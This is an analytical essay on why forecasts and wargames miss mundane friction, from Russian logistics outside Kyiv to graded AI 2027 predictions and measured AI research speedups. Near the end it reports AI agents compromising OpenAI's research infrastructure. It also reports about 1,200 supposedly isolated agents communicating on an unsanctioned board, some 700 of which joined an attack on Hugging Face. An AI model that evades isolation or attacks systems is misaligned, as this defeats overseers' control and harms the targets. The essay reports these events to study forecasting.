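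- They assumed that the supply brigade carries 1,870 tons per trip. It can deliver 5,610 tons a day at 45 miles, but only 3,740 at 90 miles.
- Supplies therefore run short somewhere between 60 and 70 miles from the depots.

Martin and colleagues also thought trucks might run longer hours early in an invasion, which could raise capacity by up to half. They noticed that Vershinin's truck total for a whole brigade nearly matches a standard reference book's total for one battalion. A reader of the Rocky Mountain Navy post argued that the real capacity was therefore about double. If so, the brigade could deliver 7,480 tons a day at 90 miles, which is plenty, but would fall about 14% short at 180 miles.

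So the calculation is good evidence that deliveries fall steeply with distance, but weak evidence about where an army would have to stop. One officer did it with a few publicly available numbers and some arithmetic, so the designers of the Baltic games could have done it too.

### What stopped the column outside Kyiv

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, three months after Vershinin's article. According to CCW's *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), it apparently meant to secure Kyiv in two days. The advance from the north was roughly 90 miles. *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023) found that the leading forces reached the city's outskirts on 25 February, but too few troops followed to sustain the attack. A week into the war, a column up to 40 miles long was stuck almost 20 miles short of the outskirts, and by 2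 April the Russians had left.

The Baltic games measured success by how fast Russian forces reached a capital. By that measure, the attack on Kyiv had nearly succeeded by its second day. The games' 60-hour result covers the fighting only up to about the point where supply starts to matter.

Plenty of evidence shows that Russian supply failed in Ukraine. Russia's battalion groups carried enough supplies for about three days, and fuel and food ran short almost at once. In the north-east, two regiments abandoned more than 40 tanks for lack of fuel. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* says that a lack of rail access and roads clogged with Russian vehicles kept fuel, ammunition and spare parts from reaching the front. In the south, where Russia had working railways, its troops advanced about 120 miles to Kherson. This contrast suggests that rail access mattered, although Ukraine also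 had fewer and less prepared defenders in the south.

But Russia's planning was also poor. According to Zabrodskyi's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, most units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion and set off without enough fuel, food or ammunition. Some of their maps were so old that whole towns were missing. With no time to coordinate, many units took the same roads and blocked the junctions. Schwartz and colleagues add that Russia attacked along six or more routes at once, so each advance had to compete with the others for supplies.

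The Russians also met resistance. North of Kyiv they outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1, and Zabrodskyi thinks they had the means to push through, but many of their soldiers weren't expecting a fight and arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Ukrainian artillery hit them when they stopped to ask where they were, and Ukrainian units they had driven past attacked the supply columns behind them.

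These causes are hard to separate, since an ambush can block a road and delay a fuel truck, leaving a tank without fuel, which its crew then abandons. Skoglund, Listou and Ekström (2022), in *Russian Logistics in the Ukrainian War*, argue that the original plan for Kyiv was probably well supplied, and that logistics failed when Russia had to switch to a different kind of operation. Martin and colleagues think the plan was barely feasible even in the best conditions. But both accounts agree that Russia hadn't prepared to supply a long fight because it didn't expect one.

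Early in the invasion, Vershinin predicted in Modern War Institute's *Russia's Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia's Advance* that Russia would pause, then recover once it had captured the railways. It never recovered around Kyiv, but it mostly did in the Donbas, where it was close to its own railways and kept its guns supplied well enough to have a major advantage in firepower until the middle of the year.

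Supply problems delayed the attack on Kyiv, and the delay mattered partly because Ukraine mobilised quickly. Within a week, it had called up reservists, turned military cadets and their teachers into infantry, and formed a new group of forces around the capital. The delay would have helped much less if Ukraine had also needed months to mobilise.

RAND's own wargamers reexamined their assumptions in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that Russia's supply problems raise doubts about whether it could sustain a fast advance on the Baltic capitals. But they pointed out that the Baltic games had assumed Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO, and warned against expecting it to repeat its mistakes. They also want designers to explain clearly why they made each assumption and how much depends on it.

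The Marine Corps University game shows how easily people can read too much into similarities between a wargame and a real war. On the fifth day of the war, its organisers were struck by how closely the Russian routes followed those in the game. But the players had virtually wiped out Ukraine's air force by day three, and the real one was still flying. The Ukrainian players had also pulled most of their troops out of the Donbas, where the real army stayed and fought. The organisers expected the Russians to learn from their early mistakes and advance slowly, but a month later the Russians were withdrawing from Kyiv.

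### Refloating the fleet

Organisers can also protect a plan from disruption after play has started. In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, a country in the Persian Gulf region. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans could not listen in. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

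The organisers returned the ships to play and continued the exercise. They also restricted Van Riper's side, for example by stopping it from shooting down aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper gave up command of the enemy side and complained that the exercise had become a scripted demonstration of the military's new concepts.

The organisers had a reasonable case for the restart. They had booked thousands of people for three weeks, and ending the exercise early would have wasted most of that time, including time that real units needed to practise landings. But although the restart made sense for training, it didn't make the eventual victory evidence that the plan works. The command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions had scripted the ending.

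Scenario writers can do much the same thing without noticing. If permits would delay the robot factories, they have a government waive the permits and continue the story. A government might do that, but writing it into the story doesn't test whether it would.

### Crimson Contagion and its findings

The US Department of Health and Human Services took a better approach in 2019 with Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, tourists bring a new flu home from China, and it infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. The players included federal agencies, a dozen states, local health departments and hospitals. Many of them would have to do the same work in a real pandemic, so their own procedures hindered them during the exercises.

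In the exercise, it was unclear whether the health department or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was in charge. The health department didn't have enough money for the response, or clear authority to direct the other agencies. States were confused about how to request equipment. American manufacturers couldn't make enough protective gear, needles and syringes, and imports wouldn't fill the gap.

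COVID-19 exposed many of the same problems within months. Hospitals ran short of masks, states competed for supplies, and in March 2020 FEMA took over the lead from the health department in the middle of the crisis. The public learned of the exercise's findings that month, when the *New York Times* published a draft report from October 2019. The White House said it had responded with an executive order on flu vaccines. The order did nothing for the supply of masks, although no government could have rebuilt its medical supply chain in so short a time.

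Crimson Contagion simulated a pandemic because its organisers wanted to practise for one, and it did not predict COVID-19. They would have found the same gaps if no pandemic had followed in the next ten years. If anything, this makes the findings more useful, because people could see that the country needed more masks without believing in a particular date or virus.

Welch describes a similar failure to act on the results of military games. The same weaknesses in supply keep turning up, and officials hear about them, but nobody has had the authority to make trade-offs across the whole military. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted that the Pentagon had no integrated way to track logistics problems across its games. Congress has since made three senior officials responsible for the military's readiness to supply its forces under attack.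 Even after a friction is found in an exercise, fixing it requires money, a decision and someone responsible for the work, and any of these can come late.

### Exercises about AI

*AI 2027* doesn't explain how the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises dealt with hiring, deliveries or repairs, so it is hard to know how much they support its timeline. The exercises may have helped the writers work out what a president or a company would want to do. But if the umpire simply allowed a million robots a month to appear, the exercises give no independent support for that figure.

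In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, the players' recommendations can reveal disagreements and missing options, but the recommendations would still have to be carried out. The cyberattack exercises for European officials lasted two turns. Suppose a cabinet in such a game orders every hospital to replace a vulnerable piece of software, which takes six weeks, and the next turn is set a week later. Most hospitals should still be vulnerable when the game ends. An umpire who treats the order as done teaches ministers that making a decision is harder than carrying it out.

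AI exercises also tend to skip what the Marines did in their opening turn. They usually begin with the crisis, when it is too late to train inspectors, buy spare equipment or agree on who is in charge. A group that starts earlier might discover that its whole plan relies on the same twelve specialists, who all work for the company they are supposed to inspect.

The AI's side needs the same treatment. A player who announces a new data centre should have to say where the power comes from, and one whose AI persuades people to build factories should have to keep those people paid and supplied. If the umpire imposes delays on only one side, the result will favour the other. The Baltic games may have had this problem, since they specified the delay in moving NATO's tanks but not the limits on Russia's trucks.

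Wargame results aren't probabilities, however good the rules are. If the AI takes over in 15 games out of 20, that doesn't mean a 75% chance of a takeover, because the same designers chose the starting position and rules every time, and the players knew they were in a game. The Baltic results had the same weakness. Repeating the games with different experts tested their tactics, but couldn't test an assumption about supply that every game shared.

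## How earlier scenarios compare with what happened

Businesses and governments have used scenarios for more than fifty years, but few have systematically checked how the scenarios turned out. The record for AI scenarios is much shorter but easier to check, because the scenarios include dates and figures, and the *AI 2027* team has published grades of its own work.

### Shell, the limits to growth and US intelligence

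The best-known successful scenarios came from the oil company Shell. In 1972 its planners, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers scenarios that included a steep rise in oil prices. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

Wack explained the reasoning in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Most forecasters had assumed that oil supply would grow to meet demand. Wack's team asked whether each producing country would want to pump that much, and noticed that some had small populations and no good use for the extra money, so they would do better to leave the oil in the ground. The scenario succeeded partly because the planners had considered an ordinary limit that others had overlooked.

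One success doesn't tell us much about the method. Shell was still writing scenarios in 1995, when a consumer boycott over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, took it by surprise. The stories people retell are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 companies write four scenarios each, and each scenario has an independent 5% chance of looking prophetic ten years later. About 19 companies will have at least one success to talk about, even if none has any skill.

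Researchers have checked *The Limits to Growth* (1972) against data more often than most earlier scenarios. A team at MIT modelled population, industry, food, pollution and resources up to 2100, under about a dozen sets of assumptions. In the standard run, growth ends in collapse during this century. Graham Turner compared three of the runs with data from 1970 to 2000 and reported in 2008 that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that newer data fitted two other runs better. One assumes twice the resources and still ends in collapse. The other assumes new technology, which keeps the decline mild.

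These runs look much alike until about 2020, so a good fit so far is evidence that the team understood growth but weak evidence about the collapse. *AI 2027* has the same problem, because its forecast of a million robots a month is for the end of 2028.

The US National Intelligence Council has published a *Global Trends* report about every four years since 1997. The 2004 edition included a scenario about a new caliphate, ten years before Islamic State declared one. The 2008 edition warned that a new respiratory illness could cause a pandemic by 2025. Before the 2012 edition, the council commissioned a review of its earlier reports. The reviewers thought the reports had often got the direction of change right but underestimated its speed, for example in China's rise. They also thought the reports had paid too little attention to crises.

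Reviews that compare old scenarios with what happened are rare. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score and seldom came with probabilities. Sets of scenarios are even harder to score, because planners who describe four futures without probabilities can point to whichever one came closest. Tetlock's experiments with experts on Canada and Japan are among the few real tests of scenarios, and in those experiments the scenarios made the forecasts worse.

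### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's essay of August 2021 is the Shell story of AI forecasting. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a co-author of the later scenario, joked that "he got it all right" and then listed some exceptions:

- The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024.
- AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, not in 2025.
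- The expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen.

The first two happened earlier than in the essay. These include the export controls, which one would expect to come late because they are a government decision.

Kokotajlo has since agreed that the essay overestimated some effects of AI, above all persuasion, although the software could write propaganda by then. One possible explanation for the overestimate is that better software supplies only the text, while a propagandist also needs accounts, an audience and people willing to change their minds.

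Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" deserves its reputation, but it is remembered partly because its predictions held up. Many people wrote about the future of AI that year, and hardly anyone rereads the essays that were wrong. His later scenarios are a better test of forecasting skill because people were paying attention to them before the outcomes were known.

### Situational Awareness after two years

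A scorecard from June 2026 graded eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay series, two years after it came out.

| Prediction | Grade | Evidence in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track | About 83% on a test of professional tasks |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track | An earlier audit roughly agreed |
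| Investment climbs towards a trillion dollars | On track | Spending ran ahead of the prediction |
| Open-source AI fades, leaving the US with a lasting lead | Wrong | Chinese open models were 3–6 months behind |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | Strong coding, but no research project done from start to finish |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027–28 | Open | More involvement, but no project |
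| AI progress explodes in 2027–29 | Too early | – |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early | – |

One reader disputed the grade on open-source AI, arguing that open models were still far behind the frontier and that investors evidently believed in the leading companies' advantage. The scorer accepted this as a fair challenge but answered that securing the best model only delays rivals if anyone can download a nearly equivalent one a few months later. That seems right, and the error is important because Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their methods like state secrets, which makes less sense if rivals can soon match them.

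Some of these grades are already out of date. The scorer noted that revenue was well short of the roughly $100 billion a year Aschenbrenner had sketched, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached that figure.

The investment result counts somewhat against the expectation that physical infrastructure will lag behind, but it measures spending rather than completed data centres. A company can pay for an electrical transformer this year and not be able to connect it until next year.

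### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on time.

The 65% is an average of "pace of progress" multipliers. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. In the simplest case, the multiplier is the time taken to reach some level in the scenario divided by the actual time. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6, or about a third.

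Over such a short period, small choices matter a lot. If both counts start a month earlier, the answer is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. (The project's own figure for valuation was 44%.)

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
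| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Uplift in AI research | Early speedup from coding AI | 17% of the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | The forecast model's central path | 104% of the predicted pace |

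The uplift figure is so low mainly because the forecasters now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had believed. Kokotajlo says that uplift has since grown about as fast as expected, from a lower base. The starting estimate was wrong, but the figure doesn't mean that AI's contribution is growing at a sixth of the predicted speed.

Progress on coding tasks ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the project's published graph, which contained a mistake, and at 104% when measured against the corrected path. A critic could reasonably hold forecasters to what they published, but the corrected path is the better test of whether their model works.

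Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged the multipliers within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project graded its own scenario, which is a reason for suspicion, but it chose the method that made progress look slower relative to the scenario.

The choice matters because the project uses the multiplier to adjust its dates. The story runs 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time superintelligence has arrived. At 65% of that pace, it would take 51 months and end in mid-2029; at 84%, it would take 39 months and end in mid-2028. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which put the takeoff somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

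This stretches everything by the same factor, but one multiplier is unlikely to work equally well for coding tests, share prices and, later, robot factories.

One qualitative miss also seems more serious than the average suggests. The leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the project estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A company with a nine-month lead can pause to check whether its AI is safe, but one with a month's lead can lose it through an ordinary delay in scheduling a committee meeting.

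### The August regrading

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. (The same update made the changes to the takeoff model that lengthened it slightly.)

It's hard to tell how much of the rise from 65% was real. The forecasters dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the missed SWE-bench prediction and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. They also split uplift into two measures, one for public models and one for models companies keep in-house. These changes are sensible, but they mean the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

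The section of *AI 2027* on early 2026, which is about coding, held up well, but the section on mid-2026, which is mostly about China, did worse. In the story, the Chinese government merges its AI companies into one national effort and prioritizes computing power. The forecasters aren't experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The story was about right on the technical gap between the countries, with Chinese models about six months behind, compared with about four months by one measure.

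OpenBrain has also improved its security enough by then to keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The forecasters didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the same rating, since neither was secure against its own AI agents. Both companies may rate higher if the rating considers only model theft.

The scenario was most wrong about how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters expected AI to become a more prominent issue, but the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI have a biased impression because they mostly hear from others who follow it. One of the forecasters agreed that, other things being equal, people should trust the survey more than the forecasters' impression.

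The same author suggested that the team should perhaps have left the public out, because public awareness doesn't change how fast AI progresses. That's fair for a forecast of AI research, but not for a forecast of catastrophe, because public pressure affects whether governments step in.

### What other people found

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and put progress about one month behind the scenario. A commenter pointed out that the scenario had only come out in April. A one-month delay on five months of predicted progress means a pace of about 83%, which is within the range the scenario's authors later gave.

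*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) is the broadest outside check. By April 2026, the tracker's author, who has no connection with the project, had judged 53 predictions with the help of AI agents that gather the evidence:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Twenty-seven of the 53 predictions were at least on track, or 27 of the 31 with a clear verdict. The tracker summarizes the pattern as risks arriving before capabilities. Most of the capability predictions were late, while events in security and government came early. Only four predictions count as behind, which is a little odd if most of the capability ones were late. Presumably some of those are under "emerging".

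The main example of a risk that arrived early was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself. The tracker matched it to Agent-2 in early 2027, which made it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared it with Agent-1, which is already a good hacker in late 2025, and that would make Mythos a few months late. FutureSearch also judged that Mythos hadn't reached the level of Agent-2, which might be able to escape and copy itself. The result depends a good deal on which sentence of a long scenario the grader matches with an event.

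In AI 2027, the Pentagon signs a contract with the leading company, OpenBrain, which later sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk because it had refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge then blocked the designation. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both cases. The events are similar, but a government blacklisting a company differs from a company sidelining its staff. The court also intervened quickly, which a story about slow officials would have missed.

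FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to the original timelines forecast, where they were the most cautious. They had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government to slow development. A year later they still thought these frictions were real, but doubted they would slow it much. Although they found the parallels "scarily close", they moved their forecast for a superhuman coder by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

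Epoch AI compared the forecasts that 421 survey respondents made for the end of 2025 with the results, which gives some indication of whether these errors are limited to one team. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
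| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents made the same two mistakes as *AI 2027*, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. The overlap isn't surprising, since the survey attracted people who think about AI in much the same way. The AI Futures Project also helped write up the results.

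In October, Todd (2026) compared more kinds of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. In its scenario, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

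Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

### From behind to ahead

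In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In *AI 2027*, this speedup happens five months later. Even the most aggressive of their own models, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance in August of such a large speedup by November. All the forecasters now think that an AI that can replace the best human researchers at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress down.

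In February, AI's effect on research was the measure furthest behind the scenario. By November, a closely related measure was months ahead of it. This is probably partly because research sped up and partly because nobody can measure the effect very well.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) gave several reasons to doubt the new forecast. One is that Anthropic may have given its researchers far more computing power for experiments. According to one model, doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Giving researchers more computing power would also make sense for a company once AI had made them more productive.

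Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. In informal polls, where Anthropic employees answered with emoji, the reported speedup reached 12 times. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speedup would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. (OpenAI asked about going back to an older model, though, and not about doing without AI, so its figure should be lower.)

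Tadepalli's best point is that METR studied only AI research. Going from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at nearly everything may depend on data from other fields that is slow to collect. If so, evidence from inside Anthropic can't show how long that step will take.

Mowshowitz (2026) collected a wide range of reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained sceptical.

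### Do the misses cluster in institutions?

The results only loosely fit what we might expect if scenario writers leave out mundane friction, which is that they would do well on software and be too early on anything that involves officials, buildings or the public.

| Kind of prediction | Early or about on time | Late or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI wins at Diplomacy; longer coding tasks | SWE-bench score; early research uplift |
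| Investment and hardware | AI investment; most computing power | A much larger training run |
| Governments and companies | US chip export controls; Pentagon contracts | Chinese consolidation; stronger company security |
| Public and customers | Revenue | AI propaganda; public concern |

Every row has misses, and two of the clearest cases where events moved faster than predicted, export controls and revenue, have nothing to do with laboratory skill. The misses about people and institutions look worse because those events didn't happen, whereas the software arrived a few months late. Part of this difference comes from scoring, since a forecast of a coding test result can be 65% right, while a forecast that a government will merge its AI companies is either right or wrong.

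There are also far too few items to settle whether institutions are harder to predict than software. A generous example would be ten independent predictions about software with three misses, and ten about institutions with five. If both kinds were equally hard to predict, institutions would still do at least that much worse about a third of the time. The real items aren't independent, and the graders chose which ones to count.

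Mundane friction doesn't explain most of the scenario's wrong predictions about institutions. As far as outsiders can tell, China's government didn't decide to merge the country's AI companies, so administrative delays didn't prevent the merger. Security is a better example of friction, since companies know many of the measures they should take but need staff, money and patience to carry them out. This friction hinders defenders, so if anything the scenario was too optimistic about security.

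The grades also don't cover the parts of *AI 2027* that critics find least realistic. The special economic zones, the robots and the lack of repair crews all come after the graded months. For the graded months, *AI 2027* described slow procurement and unreliable agents, and it mostly got those right.

### Have AI's abilities outrun its effects?

In July 2026 a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, which had paid them to criticise *AI 2040*, made a broader argument about friction. The consultant argued that AI's measured abilities have grown much faster than its effects on the world. If people 10 or 20 years ago had seen today's test scores, they would probably have imagined AIs with great political power, far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or mass unemployment among office workers. The consultant thought that none of this had happened, and that anyone who predicts a sudden jump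 in AI's power should explain why the gap between abilities and effects won't persist.

The consultant suggested three possible causes. AI may rely more on memory than people do, so it does best on tasks close to its training, and its scores make it look more versatile than it is. Weak links elsewhere in the economy may delay its effects. The consultant favoured the third explanation, that a lot of clever work may fail to produce cumulative progress. Psychology has many brilliant researchers, but their findings over several decades haven't combined into a robust understanding of the mind. The consultant expected the AI industry to gain power gradually, until in 10 to 20 years controlling AI matters about as much as controlling the American or Chinese military does now.

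Kokotajlo replied that the forecasts had erred in both directions. They had overestimated how persuasive AI would be, but AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and AI had added more to economic growth than in either of his scenarios. Faster AI research is also a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

Another commenter questioned the thought experiment. People who knew only that AI could do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability might well have predicted about $100 billion in coding revenue, which is roughly what happened. The commenter thought the surprising scores were on exams, because people had underestimated how well a fairly narrow system could do on them. The consultant answered that today's systems aren't narrow in the old sense, since a single one can pass nearly all of the old tests, yet they are still nowhere near taking over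 the world.

Part of the consultant's case now looks weaker. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its work fails to add up. But Todd also found no large effect yet on the overall economy or on employment. This doesn't contradict Kokotajlo, because AI can add more to growth than a low forecast predicted and still add little. Economic growth is also an imperfect measure here, since it includes data centre construction even if nobody finds a good use for the AI inside.

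There does seem to be a gap, though it's smaller than the thought experiment suggests, and forecasters who expected little change in the wider economy by now were right. By Alexander's argument, slow adoption in hospitals, factories and ministries would hardly delay the 2027 takeoff in *AI 2027*, because it happens inside a few companies. Slow adoption could greatly delay the scenario's robot economy of 2028 and 2029, as well as any plan that relies on ministries using AI to keep up.

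## Measured delays in building and using AI

Even at AI companies, much of the research still has to wait for people. In October 2026 Google reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind. However, a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

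The 88% is a share of changes, not hours, so it's a poor guide to speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 12% of the work by itself and the rest went no faster, research would go only 1.14 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, since people also use AI for the changes they steer. But Google's internal measure of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

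In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. His statement is compatible with the October finding if AI lets the lab release models more often without making each one much better. Alternatively, research may have sped up in the autumn. Google has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up after a run of launches. The October finding seems the better evidence, because it comes from an assessment of the whole research process.

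OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one AI agent running day and night for every researcher on duty. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects research overall to speed up less than these counts suggest, because the tasks that AI does worst take up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power is limited.

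AI has reduced some mundane friction at OpenAI, where researchers now seldom wait days for a colleague to explain an error message. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI also measured what happened when it slowed itself down. In July it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted its Astra models to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra models fell by 59%, but about 85% of that lost capacity went to other models. A safety rule that covers one model may therefore delay that model without slowing the company much.

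In July 2025, before any of these measurements, experts met to discuss whether automating AI research would greatly speed it up. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expected rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. This remains unsettled: Google found no significant speedup, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice the past pace. The companies may differ that much, or the two figures may measure different things.

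### Teams of agents

The time AI agents save researchers doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of agents. *AI 2027* describes 200,000 running copies of Agent-3, and Harms suggested that coordinating so many AI workers would use up much of their computing power. Experiments on much smaller teams partly support this.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, each with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, where agents can search in different directions, a team without a coordinator scored 9.2% higher. But on a planning task where each step depended on the ones before, every kind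 of team scored lower, by 39% to 70%. If a single agent succeeded half the time, a team would succeed 15% to 30% of the time.

A single agent remembers everything it has done. Agents in a team have to summarise their work in messages, which lose detail and use up part of the budget. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, since they had less to gain and the messages still used up budget. When agents worked independently, their errors multiplied 17.2-fold because nothing caught them before the final answer. A coordinator that checked the work limited this to 4.4-fold.

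Because the budget was fixed, these results somewhat understate what a leading AI company could gain from adding agents, since it can give each extra agent its own computing power. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from the results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best team structure in 87% of new cases. So the experiments are a better guide to which tasks suit a team than to how much a company would gain from using one.

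Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 AI agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens (small pieces of text) that the agents read and wrote. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose, but the total rose with every increase in team size. Token counts don't show whether larger teams built better applications or finished them sooner.

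Wu and colleagues took their title from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that n workers have n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs. Eight agents have 28 pairs, 32 agents have 496, and the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027* have about 20 billion. Hardly any of those pairs would need to talk, and a coordinator can cut the links to one per agent. Wu and colleagues tried using a coordinator and got work of competitive quality for a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

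This friction may hinder safety work more than attacks. An attack often needs only one of many agents to find a way in, so the agents can work separately and most can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But fixing a weakness everywhere requires every part to work with every other part, which looks more like the planning task.

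### Data centres

Extra agents need data centres to run in. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The increase equals a constant draw of 59 gigawatts, about three quarters of it for AI. AI's share would be enough for seven companies the size of OpenBrain, whose sites draw 6 gigawatts by late 2026 in the story.

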